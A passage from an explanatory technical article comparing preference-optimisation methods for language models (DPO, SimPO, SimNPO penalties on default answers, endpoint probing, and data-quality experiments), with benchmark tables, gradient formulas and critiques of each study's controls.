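| DPO | 41.84 | 39.49 | 66.90 | 70.40 |
| SimPO | 44.01 | 37.65 | 73.08 | 66.12 |
| AlphaDPO | 41.48 | 33.05 | 74.90 | 65.32 |
| DPO with unlikelihood on the default answer | 41.36 | 40.07 | – | – |
| DPO with NPO on the default answer | 43.94 | 42.76 | – | – |
| DPO with SimNPO on the default answer | 46.35 | 47.57 | 78.22 | 73.76 |

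Depending on the penalty, Llama either gained 4.5 points over DPO or lost slightly. One possible reason is that the penalties act most strongly on different tokens. The derivative of unlikelihood with respect to a token's own score is $p$, the token's probability, times a factor shared by all tokens in the answer. For NPO and SimNPO it is $1-p$, also times a shared factor. When the model could continue in several ways and its top choice has a probability of 0.5, $p$ and $1-p$ are equal. When a token completes a half-written word and has a probability of 0.99, $p$ is 0.99 and $1-p$ is 0.01, so unlikelihood puts far more of its weight on such tokens. A default answer consists of the model's top choices, so it contains many near-certain tokens, and often no other token would be correct in their place.

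The size of SimNPO's advantage is less certain. Sun tuned each penalty's settings on the same AlpacaEval scores used in the comparison, and SimNPO has one more setting to tune than NPO. On Llama, SimNPO's five best combinations of settings scored between 43.5 and 46.4, and the fifth scored below SimPO. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 46% has a standard error of very roughly 1.8 points. The evidence from Gemma is stronger because the five best combinations there all beat AlphaDPO by at least 1.9 points.

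Sun also tried other weights on Llama. Weighting by $-r$ scored 46.35, compared with 45.16 for a constant weight, 45.12 for the square of $-r$, and 44.17 for its square root. Sun suggests that the square root compresses the signal too much and the square amplifies it too much. But a constant weight removes all variation in the signal and still scored higher than the square root, so these differences may be mostly noise.

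Two controls are missing. Every weight, including the constant one, applied only while the gate was open, so we don't know whether the gate helps. Sun also didn't try putting the extra penalty on a different text, such as the rejected response, which would show whether the default answer is a particularly good target.

### When the default answer is a good one

The gate depends only on how the model ranks the stored pair, not on whether the default answer is bad. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, the default answer is probably right, but the penalty still applies if the model ranks the stored pair wrongly. Sun acknowledges that some default answers should be preserved, and that tests of safety, factual accuracy and reasoning are still needed.

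The most obvious risk is to safety, because a chat model's default answer to a harmful request is often a refusal. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, most training pairs contained two refusals. If the model ranked such a pair wrongly, this loss would also make a third refusal, the model's default answer, less likely.

Penalising the most likely answer has one advantage over penalising an unlikely one, which is that it flattens the distribution instead of concentrating it, at least until another answer takes the lead. The squeezing effect shifts probability towards the most likely answer, but here that answer is the one being penalised. In the earlier example of the author's language, one step against the unlikely word "Malay" raised "English" from 0.60 to 0.68. The same step against "English" lowers it to 0.44 and raises "Chinese" from 0.30 to 0.44. Once another answer leads, the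 penalty stays on the old default, because the reference model generated the flagged text before training.

### Endpoint probing

DPO already has a downward push of its own, and Sun's results don't show what that push contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, tried to measure it separately. They have since revised the paper under the title *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. Their method, endpoint probing, works backwards from the finished model:

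1. Train a model with DPO and save copies along the way.
2. Have the final model answer a set of prompts that were not in the training data. These answers are the endpoints.
3. Go back to each saved copy and compute two gradients, one for the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ and one for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$, the average negative log-likelihood of the endpoints.
4. Take their inner product:

$$\delta_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

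A positive score means a small training step at that moment would make the model's final answers more likely. The score is the product of gradients that governs transfer, with those final answers as the other text.

The score is useful because it splits into parts. With $\omega=\beta\sigma(\cdot)$ for DPO's built-in weight, treated as a constant, the gradient of the DPO loss is the sum of the gradients of

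$$\mathcal{L}^+=-\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}^-=\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The scores of the positive and negative parts add up to the score of the whole loss, so each part's contribution is visible at every stage of the same training run.

### The negative part matters late and on unfamiliar prompts

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and tested each on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and on prompts from HH-RLHF, a separate set of requests for help. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the negative part of training had no clear effect on the final answers.

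On the unfamiliar prompts, the positive part of training at first moved Pythia towards its final answers, while the negative part moved it away from them. The negative part began to help at around step 3,500, and after about step 5,500 the positive part worked against the final answers. Qwen showed a similar reversal. The two gradients remained similar in size throughout, so the change came from their directions.

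Wang and colleagues suggest that the model eventually overfits to the preferred responses, after which the negative part takes over through the squeezing effect. If so, squeezing is part of how DPO works on new prompts, as well as a source of damage.

The choice of endpoints may favour this result, because they are greedy answers, which consist of the tokens whose probability squeezing tends to raise. The reversal also appeared when the final Qwen model sampled its answers, but at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, which still favour likely tokens. The score also doesn't measure quality, so it can be positive even if a model's final answers are worse than the ones it gave halfway through.

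The reversal also appeared in a version of DPO that collects new pairs from the model as it trains. But in PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods, the negative part opposed the final answers at every stage. With NPO alone on the TOFU unlearning task, the penalty pointed towards the final answers throughout, but the alignment between the two gradients fell almost to zero within 70 updates.

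### Removing each part of DPO

Wang and colleagues removed each part of the DPO loss during the phase in which it worked against the final answers, and both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval. One set of runs used only the positive part from the start, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. Another set continued from a later point of ordinary DPO training, step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, with only the negative part. GPT-5.5 judged each model's answers against those of its version before DPO.

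Early in training, the negative part therefore seems to stop the model from relying too heavily on the preferred responses, and later the positive part seems to stop the negative part from making the model collapse. The experiment never removes the negative part late in training, when it is supposed to shape the answers, though that would test the main finding most directly.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the two parts changing weights, $2(1-\lambda_t)$ for the positive and $2\lambda_t$ for the negative, with $\lambda_t$ rising from 0 to 1. Their chosen schedule for Pythia used only the positive part for the first 2,500 steps, almost as in the first ablation, then shifted gradually until only the negative part remained at step 6,500. They report that such schedules beat ordinary DPO. Several alternatives to the chosen schedule reached 84–88% on Qwen, against 72% for DPO, and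 70–78% on Llama-3-8B, against 67%. The model may therefore not need negative training early on if it gets some later. The ablation would have missed this because it tested the models while the negative part was still absent.

The stopping point for these schedules has to be chosen carefully. In the paper's original version, the same schedule for Pythia noticeably reduced performance late in training, once the negative part dominated. The revised version uses separate validation prompts to choose the stopping point, which makes the comparison fairer than choosing it on AlpacaEval. But the results are raw win rates, which answer length can distort badly. In Sun's experiments on Gemma, DPO beat AlphaDPO by 5 points on the raw win rate but lost by 8 after correction for length.

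### How bad the rejected response needs to be

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines negative training by changing the data. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only been through ordinary fine-tuning, and used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst. They then varied the quality of either the preferred or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. The table shows the results on UltraFeedback. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions.

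| Preferred / rejected response | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
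| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the best response only | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

Replacing the best preferred responses with low-quality ones lowered performance on AlpacaEval by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected responses with high-quality ones lowered it by only 2.9. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the drops were 5.7 and 1.3 points. In a separate test with identical preferred responses, widening the quality gap by using worse rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

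The paper reports no steady trend as the rejected responses get worse. On UltraFeedback, however, three of the five scores (AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval) rise each time the rejected responses get worse, so their quality probably does have a small effect.

The researchers conclude from their theory, too, that the preferred responses matter most, although the formula behind it treats the two sides alike. If the preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

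$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a response twice as common among the preferred as among the rejected gains a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, over one that is equally common in both, and a response half as common loses the same factor. But where $\pi_w$ is close to zero, $\pi_l$ makes little difference because the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is tiny anyway. Replacing one kind of terrible rejected answer with another therefore changes little if neither kind appears among the preferred responses.

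### Whether the two findings conflict

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Wang and colleagues removed the downward push, while the data-quality experiments kept it and changed which responses it applied to. A model can need some push away from poor answers without being sensitive to exactly how poor they are.

The results come closest to conflicting in a version of DPO where the preferred responses stay fixed and the model in training supplies the rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that, for small $\beta$, this is almost the same as fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a mild pull towards the reference model. This is because the effects of pushing down a model's own random samples cancel out on average, which also limits bootstrapping. In the experiment, this version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8, with differences of less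 than 1 point on the other four tests. The negative part contributed very little there, but only because the rejected responses were the model's own random samples. In Wang and colleagues' run with newly collected pairs, the rejected response was the worse of two samples, so the push didn't cancel out. The push against default answers in Sun's method doesn't cancel out either, since greedy decoding always picks the same answer.

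The last row of the table gives a rough estimate of what ordinary rejected responses add. DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones scored less than 1 point higher than fine-tuning on the best responses alone on AlpacaEval and GSM8K, but 3 points higher on MMLU and IFEval and 5 points higher on TruthfulQA. With high-quality rejected responses, DPO did worse than fine-tuning on AlpacaEval and GSM8K and gained at most 2 points on the other three tests. Penalising rejected responses did help, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but much of the benefit depended on those responses being poor.

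All these scores measure general quality, and neither paper counted how often a model produced a particular kind of undesired text. To reduce such text, the content of the rejected responses may matter much more than their overall quality. The formula for the optimal model depends on how common a response is in the preferred and rejected data. The same reasoning suggests that DPO would do little to suppress an invented comparison or a stock phrase that appears equally often in both, however bad the rejected responses are in other ways.
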